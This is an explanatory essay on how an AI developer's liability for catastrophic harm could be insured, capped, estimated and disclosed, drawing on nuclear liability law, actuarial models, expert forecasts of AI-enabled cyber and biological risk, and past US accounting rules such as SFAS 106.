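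Developers can buy some insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The full $300 million would pay for a few hundred serious injuries but only 0.075% of Exposure C. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Anthropic has also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

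The state is the payer of last resort. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a fund that paid victims about $7 billion over the next three years, though no law had required the government to compensate them. After an AI catastrophe, a government would face similar pressure to compensate victims. Part of the $1.8 billion missing from the developer's expected liability is therefore an implicit contingent liability of the state, the kind that the IMF found so costly and EU governments mostly leave out of their reports.

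### How the United States capped nuclear liability

The US government once settled a similar question in advance. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from unlimited claims, and private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per plant. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the companies' liability at $560 million.

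Industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Today an operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they own, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, the limit on liability. If the damage exceeds that limit, the act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress extended the scheme in 2024 for another 40 years.

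The arrangement benefits victims, who get a known sum without years of argument over fault. It also gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of its competitors' plants. But the cap removes the incentive to prevent damage beyond $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then almost $190 billion, including dismantling the plant. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the US cap was worth about $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at $600,000 in 2008.

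The nuclear pool works because about 95 reactors can share a loss, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. If the six that signed the White House accord each pledged $10 billion, their pool would total $60 billion, or 15% of the harm in Exposure C. Their pledges would also be less certain to be paid than those of electricity companies, because a catastrophe that turned the public against AI could ruin all six at once.

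### Proposals to make developers pay more

Strict liability would raise *q*, the chance that the developer is liable. Kahn compares it to the rule that tiger owners must pay for any injury their animal causes, however careful they were. If victims then always won, expected liability for C would double to $0.4 billion, as under the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

Kahn lists several drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The second is plausible because a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from it to pay damages with and can't stop people from removing the safeguards. Supporters of strict liability can answer that this is a reason for caution, because the harm is the same whether or not the model was free. The third is also plausible, because a developer that has to pay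 for whatever a law firm does with its model may prefer to offer legal services itself and control how the model is used. A rule limited to catastrophic harm would affect fewer customers.

Strict liability does not change the $80 billion cap. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the amount above the cap earlier, through punitive damages. If a model caused a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for both the harm and the uninsurable risk it took.

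Suppose the developer has a 10% chance each year of such a warning accident, which would cause $100 million of harm. Exposure C leaves $1.8 billion of expected harm unpaid, so the punitive damages should be

$1.8 billion ÷ 0.1 = $18 billion

The developer could pay this, and its expected cost would match the $2 billion that society risks. If the chance of a warning accident were only 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $180 billion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof. If no warning accident came before the catastrophe, or if the accident injured nobody, like the false tip to the police in Philadelphia, there would be no award.

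US law is a bigger obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them to drop that requirement. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the ratio here would be 180 to 1. The Court has sometimes compared an award with the harm that could have happened, which would support Weil. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Weil's proposal would create the right incentives in theory, but the Supreme Court would probably have to loosen these limits for it to work.

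Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available to victims. Weil also recommends it, with minimum cover that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe could demand safeguards or charge more for a riskier model. But nobody sells $100 billion of cover for such a risk, so a requirement that high would amount to a ban. Some supporters would accept this because they think a developer should not release a model whose risks no one will insure. Schwarcz and Wolff question whether insurers would improve safety, because they find that cybersecurity insurers have done little to make their customers safer. A smaller requirement, with a pool to cover losses above it as in the nuclear industry, seems more realistic, but it would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uncovered.

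The table shows what victims of Exposure C could expect to receive under different laws, excluding punitive damages. It assumes that strict liability claims always succeed and that insurance adds to the developer's own $80 billion.

| Law | Calculation | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of liability, no insurance | 0.005 × 0.5 × $80 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Strict liability | 0.005 × $80 billion | $0.4 billion |
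| 50% chance of liability, $100 billion of insurance | 0.005 × 0.5 × $180 billion | $0.45 billion |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of insurance | 0.005 × $180 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Strict liability with a cap of $16 billion, as for nuclear plants | 0.005 × $16 billion | $0.08 billion |

If a legislature replaced a nuclear-style liability cap with ordinary strict liability, a developer's accurately reported expected liability could become five times as high, even if its model had not changed. This is because the disclosure covers only what the law would make the developer pay. To show investors or the public the full $2 billion, a rule would have to require disclosure of expected harm, most of which the developer would not have to pay for.

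## Whether the expected liability can be estimated

For Exposure C, the invented developer's $400 billion catastrophe, the 0.5% annual probability and the 50% chance of liability are both assumptions. A real developer would have to estimate them. Actuaries, who estimate losses for insurers, have a standard method for this that works well for Exposure A, the routine claims, but poorly for Exposure C.

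### The frequency-severity model

An actuary estimates separately how many loss events a year will bring (the frequency) and how much each will cost (the severity). The year's total loss is

*S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ

where *n* is the number of events and each *X* is the cost of one of them. If the cost of an event doesn't depend on how many there are, the mean total is the mean number of events times the mean cost.

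The mean doesn't show how bad a year could get, so the actuary also simulates many possible years. She chooses a probability distribution for the number of events and another for the cost of each. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), actuaries use a lognormal distribution for motor claims and a Pareto distribution, which allows for more extreme losses, for fire claims. A computer then randomly draws the number of events and a cost for each, and adds up the costs. It repeats this, say, 100,000 times and sorts the totals by size.

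The expected loss is the average of the 100,000 totals. The 99% value at risk is the total that only the worst 1,000 years exceed. The 99% expected shortfall is the average of those 1,000 years' totals, so it also reflects how large the losses are in those years.

Suppose the developer expects about 20,000 claims like those in Exposure A next year, with a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000. If the claims are independent, the results are roughly:

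- expected loss: $100 million
- 99% value at risk: $103.7 million
- 99% expected shortfall: $104.2 million

Even in a very bad year, the developer would pay only about 4% more than average, because unusually large and small claims mostly cancel out. The textbook chapter *Aggregate Loss Models* describes this pooling of risks as the reason insurance companies exist.

The worst case is further from the mean when a portfolio's losses are fewer or vary more. In an example from Actuarial Review, a portfolio has an expected loss of $5 million and a 99% value at risk of $17 million. Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, lowers the value at risk to $5.7 million. These figures are useful because the actuary has good grounds for the distributions she starts with.

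### Claims that arrive together

Users of the same AI model share its flaws, so their claims are not independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a faulty update multiplies the number of claims by ten. The expected loss rises from $100 million to $145 million:

95% × $100 million + 5% × $1,000 million = $145 million

The 99% value at risk rises much more, from $104 million to about $1 billion. The developer could easily overlook this, because there is a 77% chance that its last five years of records include no such update.

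Specialists disagree about how serious this problem is. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says natural catastrophes have clearer limits in place and time than AI failures (Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). A hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, but a faulty model could harm users in both places on the same day. Another broker, Guy Carpenter, thinks AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers, though it probably makes cyber losses more frequent and severe (Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*). If Guy Carpenter is right, modellers can adjust the figures in their existing scenarios, but if Gallagher Re is right, they need new scenarios in which thousands of customers claim at once.

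Insurers also lack data on who depends on which model. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, points out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not easily what it uses Claude for. An AI developer should have better data, since it knows how many customers run each version of its models, although it may not know what they do with the answers.

Past records also go out of date quickly. Attackers adapt to new defences, so risk models built on past attacks soon lose their value, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes. AI developers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may be able to help with a serious cyberattack even if its predecessor could not.

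### When the average loss has no stable value

Even if the developer knew how many accidents to expect, it might not be able to estimate their average cost. In a Pareto distribution, the probability that a loss *X* exceeds an amount *x* is

P(*X* > *x*) = (*θ* / *x*)^*α*

where *θ* is the smallest possible loss and *α* is the tail exponent. A lower exponent makes extreme losses more likely. The mean is

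*αθ* / (*α* − 1) if *α* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

Suppose every accident costs at least $10 million. The last column of the table assumes that the developer is always liable for the full cost but can pay no more than its $80 billion of assets.

| Tail exponent | Chance that an accident costs over $1 billion | Mean cost | Mean payment by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | $20 million | $20 million |
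| 1.5 | 0.10% | $30 million | $30 million |
| 1.2 | 0.40% | $60 million | $52 million |
| 1.1 | 0.63% | $110 million | $69 million |
| 1.01 | 0.95% | $1,010 million | $96 million |
| 1 | 1.00% | Infinite | $100 million |
| 0.7 | 3.98% | Infinite | $471 million |

If the exponent falls from 1.1 to 1.01, the chance of a loss above $1 billion rises by half, but the mean loss rises ninefold. At an exponent of 1, losses between $10 million and $100 million add about $23 million to the mean. Each further tenfold range, starting with $100 million to $1 billion, adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite.

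Real losses are finite because there is only so much wealth to destroy, but one new disaster can exceed all earlier losses combined. Chen and Wang (2024) explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that statisticians use infinite-mean models because they sometimes fit the data better, and because the average of past losses may never settle down as more data arrive.

Chen and Wang collect exponents measured by other researchers, which range from 0.6 to 0.7 for both cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Nobody knows the exponent for harm from AI models. If it were similar to the one for cyber losses, the expected harm per accident would be infinite in the model.

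A developer could not easily measure the tail exponent either. One common method uses only the largest 1% to 5% of losses, so a record of 1,000 accidents would provide at most 50 useful data points. If those 50 points gave an estimate of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.4. The mean cost would be $35 million at the top of that range and infinite at an exponent of 1 or below.

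*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes how analysts can avoid an infinite mean by cutting the distribution off at some maximum loss or by making extreme losses rarer than the Pareto formula implies. Chen and Wang warn that these corrections can give varying or misleading results. The developer's assets set an actual maximum on its liability, so estimates of expected liability are more stable than estimates of expected harm. Even so, the developer's mean payment in the table varies by a factor of more than 20.

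### A hundredfold range for Exposure C

The example fixes the size of the loss for Exposure C, and the main difficulty is estimating its probability. The next table varies that probability while keeping the 50% chance of liability, the $80 billion of assets and the assumption of no insurance.

| Annual probability of C | Expected harm | Expected liability | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
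|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion | None | $2 billion |
| 0.5% | $2 billion | $0.2 billion | None | $20 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion | $2 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |

Expected liability ranges from $20 million to $2 billion a year. Value at risk at the 99% level is even less helpful. It is zero in the first two rows, because the developer would pay nothing in more than 99% of years, and equals the developer's entire net assets in the third. A developer could therefore truthfully report a value at risk of zero while facing a risk of bankruptcy. Expected shortfall at least shows that a very large loss is possible.

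Developers won't soon learn the annual probability of a catastrophe by waiting to see whether one happens. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the annual probability is 0.05%, 95% if it is 0.5%, and 60% if it is 5%. A decade without one would be weak evidence against the highest figure and would barely help a developer choose between the other two. To reject a probability of 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer would need about 600 years without a catastrophe, with the risk unchanged throughout.

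### Scenario models of cyberattacks

Without a record of catastrophes, researchers can break one down into steps and estimate each step separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine types of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Their basic formula is

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

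They first used police data, security companies' reports and case studies to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. Then they estimated how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cybersecurity tests. A simulation combined the estimates into a range for each type of attack.

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 the researchers had approached. The nine answered separately, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their answers. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, because suitable people were scarce and the process was demanding.

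The AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, including the model of espionage by states. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. The narrower ranges left out some of the extreme losses, which lowered the average. For the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the increase in risk estimated by the human experts was sometimes more than ten times the increase estimated by the simulated experts.

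When expected harm is estimated by multiplying several factors, the errors in those factors multiply too. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. Doubling all four factors would raise it to $3.2 billion, and halving them would lower it to $12.5 million.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think their method handles extreme losses poorly, because experts find it hard to include rare disasters in an estimate of the average. The method also ignores improvements in defence. The most capable model they considered for some of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026.

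A developer would need several more steps to get from the harm to its own liability. Suppose AI raises the yearly harm from one type of attack by $100 million, attackers use the developer's model for 30% of that increase, and courts make it pay for 10% of the resulting damage:

$100 million × 30% × 10% = $3 million

There is no reliable data for either percentage, because victims often don't know which model an attacker used and courts have barely begun to decide such cases.

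Some researchers would represent the whole chain as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes this for deciding when a cyber risk has become too high. Such a network can include connections between factors that simpler models leave out, but someone must estimate those connections too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the number of possible pairwise connections rises from 10 with 5 factors to 45 with 10 factors. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

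### A model of biological misuse

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examines a risk closer to Exposure C: an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with some scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom the authorities would stop
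- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would start an epidemic
- the number of deaths

Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15% without further help from AI. It would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus and also helped attackers with planning, assuming no new safeguards. The increase corresponds to about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion.

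His 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%. If a single developer faced this entire risk, with the same assets and chance of liability as in Exposure C, its expected liability would be between $0.06 billion and $5.2 billion a year. The hundredfold range in the table for Exposure C is therefore reasonable.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their median probability was 0.6%, with a range from 0.1% to 3.3%. This is fairly close to Righetti's estimate, but they may have stayed near his numbers because they were working from his model.

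### What panels of experts estimate

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked a larger group of 46 experts to estimate the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They put it at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Their estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. A developer relying on the experts' timetable would have reported the lower risk for years after the higher one applied.

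The same study suggests that safeguards matter as much as capabilities. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the experts' estimate would be 1.25% a year. It would fall to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A developer could therefore justify figures that differ about threefold by changing its assumptions about other companies' precautions.

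*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 types of risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if nobody took further precautions, and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, near the top of the range for Exposure C.

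The 95% confidence interval for the 21% estimate runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It measures how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of experts, so a larger panel could narrow the interval without making the estimate more accurate. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Between May and June 2026, another panel considered a milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. The experts gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by then.

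| Study | Event | Median or mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by an individual or very small group with AI's help | 1.0% a year |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, once AI matches top virologists | 1.5% a year |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% in five years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | About 16% by 2031 |

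The last two estimates are hard to reconcile, because an event with 50 deaths should be far more likely than one with a million, but the panel that considered the milder event gave the lower probability. This may be partly because Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harm, such as damage to democracy. They note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

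Choosing better forecasters may not help much. A 2022 tournament included 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed equally well overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Those questions were about the near term, so the result is only weak evidence of who is better at judging rare catastrophes.

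Experts can give more useful estimates when they have a record of past losses. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicts $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The second forecast is only about 50% higher than the first, and anyone can check them in 2031.

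### What insurers and incident records add

Insurers have long estimated losses from rare natural disasters. The *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026), from the risk data company Verisk, puts the average annual insured property loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion and attributes a quiet year to luck rather than lower risk. Verisk's modellers can draw on physics and long records of storms and earthquakes, but there is no equivalent of either for AI.

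Cyber insurance may be a better comparison. In 2019, Guy Carpenter and the modelling company CyberCube built a model from 23 catastrophe scenarios, gave each a frequency and a severity, and applied them to a hypothetical insurance portfolio of $2.6 billion (Insurance Journal, 2019). Modellers could do the same for AI, but Laux and colleagues, who work for CyberCube, have so far mostly described what could go wrong, sorting AI losses into six groups that include bad advice, bad decisions by autonomous systems and failures in the AI supply chain.

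CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* gives a 25% chance that claims for cyber insurers as a group will exceed their plans by 10 percentage points of premiums, and a 10% chance that they will exceed them by 20 points. For an insurer with $1 billion of premiums, these overruns would be $100 million and $200 million. These figures estimate how far a normal business might miss its plan and don't give the probability of a $400 billion catastrophe. Insurance Day's *AI cyber risks outpacing insurers’ ability to price and model exposures* reports a warning from the broker Lockton Re that insurers are struggling to price and model AI cyber risk.

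Incident databases could eventually provide the frequencies and severities that actuaries need, but they currently contain too little data. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu et al., 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 well-documented conversations in which a chatbot or similar system misbehaved. Legal liability was the main harm to the company running the system in just over 10% of the incidents analysed, and financial loss was the main harm in only two. In one of those two, Alphabet's market value fell by $100 billion after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in a promotional video. That case would dominate any average, although it was a fall in the share price and not a debt.

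Le Jeune and colleagues graded severity only as high, medium or low. An actuary would need dollar amounts, and would also need the number of conversations that caused no harm to calculate a rate. The 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings also lack cost figures.

### Whether a poor estimate is worse than none

Critics of publishing a figure for Exposure C can point out that there is no agreed way to calculate it. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must use "state of the art" methods to model the most serious risks, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those methods are. Two honest developers with equally dangerous models could report $20 million and $2 billion. Investors would probably compare the figures anyway and prefer the developer with the lower one. A dishonest developer could try several methods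 and publish the lowest result.

Supporters answer that leaving C out amounts to reporting zero. That is true of the accounts, but an analyst can read the risk factors and add her own estimate. She would be guessing, though, without the developer's information, such as how often users attempt dangerous tasks and how often the safeguards fail.

Murray and colleagues published their numbers despite the uncertainty because specific figures let experts see where they disagree. An expert can argue that an estimate of 50 groups of attackers should be 500, whereas a statement that misuse "could be material" is too vague to correct. This is a good reason to publish the assumptions, but it doesn't make the final total reliable.

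The critics have the better case against a single figure, but the supporters are right that a range with its assumptions would be useful. Shareholders can learn something even from a range as wide as $20 million to $2 billion a year. The top of that range is only 2.5% of the developer's net assets, so C would not greatly reduce the company's value in an average year. The annual chance that C bankrupts the developer matters more to a lender, and it runs from 0.025% to 2.5%. That is roughly the difference between a very safe corporate borrower and a speculative one, so the lender might reasonably ask for better evidence before charging the safe borrower's rate.

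### What an auditor could check

Auditors already test estimates that nobody can verify on the day the accounts appear. Under US auditing standards, they can examine the company's method, data and assumptions, make their own estimate for comparison, or look at events since the end of the financial year. They also compare earlier estimates with the actual results to see whether managers tend to err in one direction.

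All of these tests can be applied to an insurer's reserves for unpaid claims. Suppose an insurer has paid $60 million so far for last year's car accidents, and its payments for earlier years' accidents grew by half from this stage until the last claim closed. It would expect to pay $90 million in total and hold a reserve of $30 million. The auditor can check the payments against claim files, repeat the calculation and ask an actuary whether claims now take longer to settle. A few years later, anyone can compare the actual total with the $90 million estimate. US accounting rules require insurers to publish up to ten years of such comparisons, so readers can also judge how accurate their past estimates were.

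An auditor could test the developer's estimate for Exposure A in the same way after a few years of claims. For Exposure B, the lawsuit, she could ask the developer's lawyers for their view and eventually compare it with the verdict. She will probably never be able to make such a comparison for Exposure C. She could commission her own expert panel, but the published studies give her little reason to expect it to agree with the developer's.

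However, the auditor could confirm some of the inputs for C, including the developer's assets, the limits and exclusions of its insurance, and the number of customers who depend on each model. She could also check that the developer had not left out unfavourable safety tests, and ask whether it had used the same probability when it bought insurance or briefed its board. A developer that gave its insurer a probability of 0.05% and its board 2% would have to explain the difference.

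Companies' valuations of rarely traded assets, such as shares in start-ups, are a partial precedent. Companies use models with assumptions that outsiders can't observe, and US rules require listed companies to disclose the important assumptions and their ranges. Auditors accept these values despite considerable uncertainty. But a start-up usually raises money, finds a buyer or fails within a few years, and its actual price then shows whether the assumptions were reasonable.

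For C, an auditor could confirm that the expected liability is $0.2 billion if the probability is 0.5%, but she could not confirm the probability itself. She would have to state this clearly in her opinion, or readers might think she had confirmed both.

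## What earlier disclosure rules changed

No AI developer has yet had to publish an estimate of its liability, so the best evidence on the effects of requiring one comes from rules for other companies. Since 1990, US authorities have tried to make companies report several kinds of uncertain cost. Rules on retired workers' health care and on pollution took effect, but wider disclosure of lawsuits and a rule on climate risk did not. The objections that stopped them would also apply to a rule for AI developers.

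### Retiree health benefits

Many large American employers used to promise their workers health care after retirement. Most recorded the cost only when they paid the bills, so a promise to a 40-year-old appeared nowhere in the accounts for decades. In 1990 FASB approved Statement No. 106, which most large companies had to apply by 1993. It required a company to estimate its future payments, discount them to present value and record the cost over the years each employee worked. The company could record the cost of benefits employees had already earned all at once or spread it over up to 20 years.

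An employer knew it would have to pay something, unlike the defendant in a lawsuit, but had little idea how much, because the amount depended on how long people would live and what medicine would cost in 30 years. In 1984 FASB had asked companies to disclose only the current year's cost, and many could not work out even that, according to Chollet's *Is Retiree Health Insurance Crowding Out Retiree Cash Benefits?* (1994). She cites an official estimate that the total liability was close to $300 billion in 1989, about twice what employers paid for all health insurance that year. An accountant at Arthur Andersen later told *CFO* magazine that some companies had been "genuinely clueless" about the long-term cost.

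General Motors recognised its whole backlog of retiree health care costs at once. It lost $23.5 billion in 1992, of which $22.2 billion was the charge for those costs, as Black (1993) reported in *General Motors dollars 23.5bn in red*. The loss came to $38.28 a share, and the shares opened at $39.25 on the day it was announced. Investors evidently did not think the company had lost almost all its value, but the charge greatly changed its balance sheet. GM had forecast a slightly smaller charge of $21 billion, and even that would cut shareholders' equity by more than two-thirds, according to The Independent's *GM predicts huge acounting loss*.

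Many employers then cut the benefits. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas recognised a liability of $2.48 billion for 1992 and ended health benefits for its non-union employees in January 1993. GM stopped offering retiree health care to salaried staff hired from 1993 on. Researchers have since argued about whether the rule or rising medical costs caused these cuts.

The most direct test is *SFAS No. 106 and Benefit Reductions in Employer-Sponsored Retiree Health Care Plans*, by Mittelstaedt and colleagues (1995). They compared three explanations for the cuts, which were the rule's effect on a company's reported figures, financial weakness, and growth in the company's own health costs. Reported figures can matter even if nobody is fooled by them, because loan agreements often refer to them. Suppose a company has debts of $10 billion, equity of $4 billion and a loan that the bank can recall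 if debts exceed three times equity. If the company recognises another $2 billion of liabilities, its equity falls to $2 billion and the ratio rises from 2.5 to 6. Mittelstaedt and colleagues found strong support for an effect of this kind after controlling for the other two explanations. They concluded that the rule was not the only cause, because the companies that cut benefits were also financially weaker and had higher health costs.

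Employers were cutting retiree health benefits before the rule took effect, but the timing doesn't settle whether the rule caused the cuts. Chollet's figures show that the share of employees at larger firms whose health cover would continue after early retirement fell from 82% in 1986 to 42% in 1991, though part of that fall is because the later surveys included smaller firms. In a separate survey of nearly 300 employers, more than a third had made retirees pay more in 1988 or 1989. Costs may have been the real reason for these early cuts, or employers may have expected the rule, since FASB had been working on it for years.

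The decline also continued long after the rule took effect. According to KFF's *2017 Employer Health Benefits Survey*, 40% of large firms with health plans covered retirees in 1999, 32% in 2007 and 25% in 2017. A rule from 1993 can explain a sharp early adjustment more easily than cuts made 20 years later. The Employee Benefit Research Institute (2005) nevertheless held, when the decline was already well advanced, that SFAS 106 had triggered most of the changes. It seems most likely that the rule brought forward cuts that rising costs would eventually have caused, and gave managers a convenient reason for them.

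The accounting researcher Julia D'Souza told CFO that the rule "was simply the scapegoat" for cuts that companies already wanted to make. In her sample of 1,062 companies, 62% recognised the whole backlog at once, and 14.2% of these later reduced benefits, compared with 7.1% of those that spread the cost. Taking the full charge first could also raise later profits. If a company then cut benefits, its recorded liability was larger than what it now owed, and it could add the difference back to profit over the following years. Caterpillar took a charge of $3.39 billion for 1992 and capped its benefits in the same year. The resulting credits raised its pre-tax earnings by an average of 49 cents a share each year through 1998.

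This looks a lot like the "cookie jar" reserves that accountants worry about, but some of it has an innocent explanation. Medical costs were growing at double-digit rates in 1992 and then slowed unexpectedly, so even honest estimates turned out too high. D'Souza's percentages also imply cuts at only about 120 of the 1,062 companies.

Cutting retirees' health benefits removes the liability from the employer's books, but someone still has to pay for their treatment. Bunsis and Riffe, in *Cost/Benefit Tradeoffs Relating To Reductions In Postretirement Health Care Benefits*, found that some employers partly made up for the cuts with larger pensions. Otherwise the cost moved to retirees and the government. At GM, where union contracts protected most of the benefits, the liability grew to about $77 billion by the end of 2004.

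### Whether recognition affects readers more than a note

SFAS 106 also gave researchers a chance to compare two ways of presenting the same liability. Some companies had published an estimate in a note before they had to recognise the amount. If investors read notes carefully, moving the figure to the balance sheet should not change what they think the company is worth. Researchers test this with an equation of roughly the following form:

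market value = *a* + *b* × net assets before the liability − *c* × liability

Leaving tax aside, *c* is close to 1 if investors subtract each dollar of the liability in full, and 0 if they ignore it. A lower *c* for disclosed liabilities than for recognised ones suggests that investors give less weight to a liability reported only in a note.

*The value relevance of financial statement recognition vs. disclosure* applied this approach to 229 companies that had disclosed an estimate before recognising the liability. It found some evidence that investors gave more weight to recognised liabilities, but the result was modest and depended on the statistical model. The difference may instead reflect better estimates, since companies had an extra year or two to improve them before recognition. *Recognition and Disclosure Reliability* (Davis-Friday, Liu and Mittelstaedt, 2004) tested how reliable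 investors thought the figures were, and its results also suggest that investors trusted the recognised ones more.

Jeremy Michels made a cleaner comparison in *Disclosure versus Recognition* (2017). Under the timing test, a company whose year ends in December recognises the damage from a December hurricane but only describes the damage from a January one in a note. Companies can't choose the date of a hurricane, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. Investors still responded more strongly to the recognised losses.

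The effect of disclosure also depends on who reads the accounts. In 2006 FASB made companies move the shortfall in their pension funds from the notes to the balance sheet. *Does recognition versus disclosure affect value relevance?* examined the years 1999 to 2007 and found that share prices reflected pension liabilities in the notes more fully at companies with more analysts and large institutional shareholders. The move to the balance sheet then increased the liabilities' effect on share prices. A note about AI liability would therefore probably reach Alphabet's shareholders, who employ people to read notes, but might have less effect at a smaller developer.

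Recognition doesn't always matter to investors. *Impact of accounting choices on firm valuation and earnings quality* compared 50 companies that took the whole SFAS 106 charge at once with 50 similar ones that spread it over time, and found that investors ignored the one-time charge. Investors could ignore it because both groups had published the size of the liability.

Together, these studies favor recognition, but the difference is not large when the note contains a good figure. None compared a figure on the balance sheet with a warning without a figure, which is what readers now get for Exposure C, the invented developer's $400 billion catastrophe.

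### Polluted land

Liability for polluted land is a closer match for liability for harm from AI, because companies didn't take it on by contract. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, a company that had sent waste to a dump could be liable for the whole clean-up, even if it had broken no law at the time and others had used the same dump. The company often did not know for years how much work the government would demand or how many other polluters could still pay.

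Companies dealt with this uncertainty very differently. They commonly subtracted the money they hoped to get from insurers. A company facing a $100 million clean-up could report a liability of zero if it had claimed $100 million on its insurance, even if the insurer was refusing to pay. In a 1992 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, 62% of companies said they knew of environmental exposures that were not yet in their accounts. According to an SEC speech, this inconsistency was the background to Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 92 (SAB 92), which the agency's staff published in June 1993.

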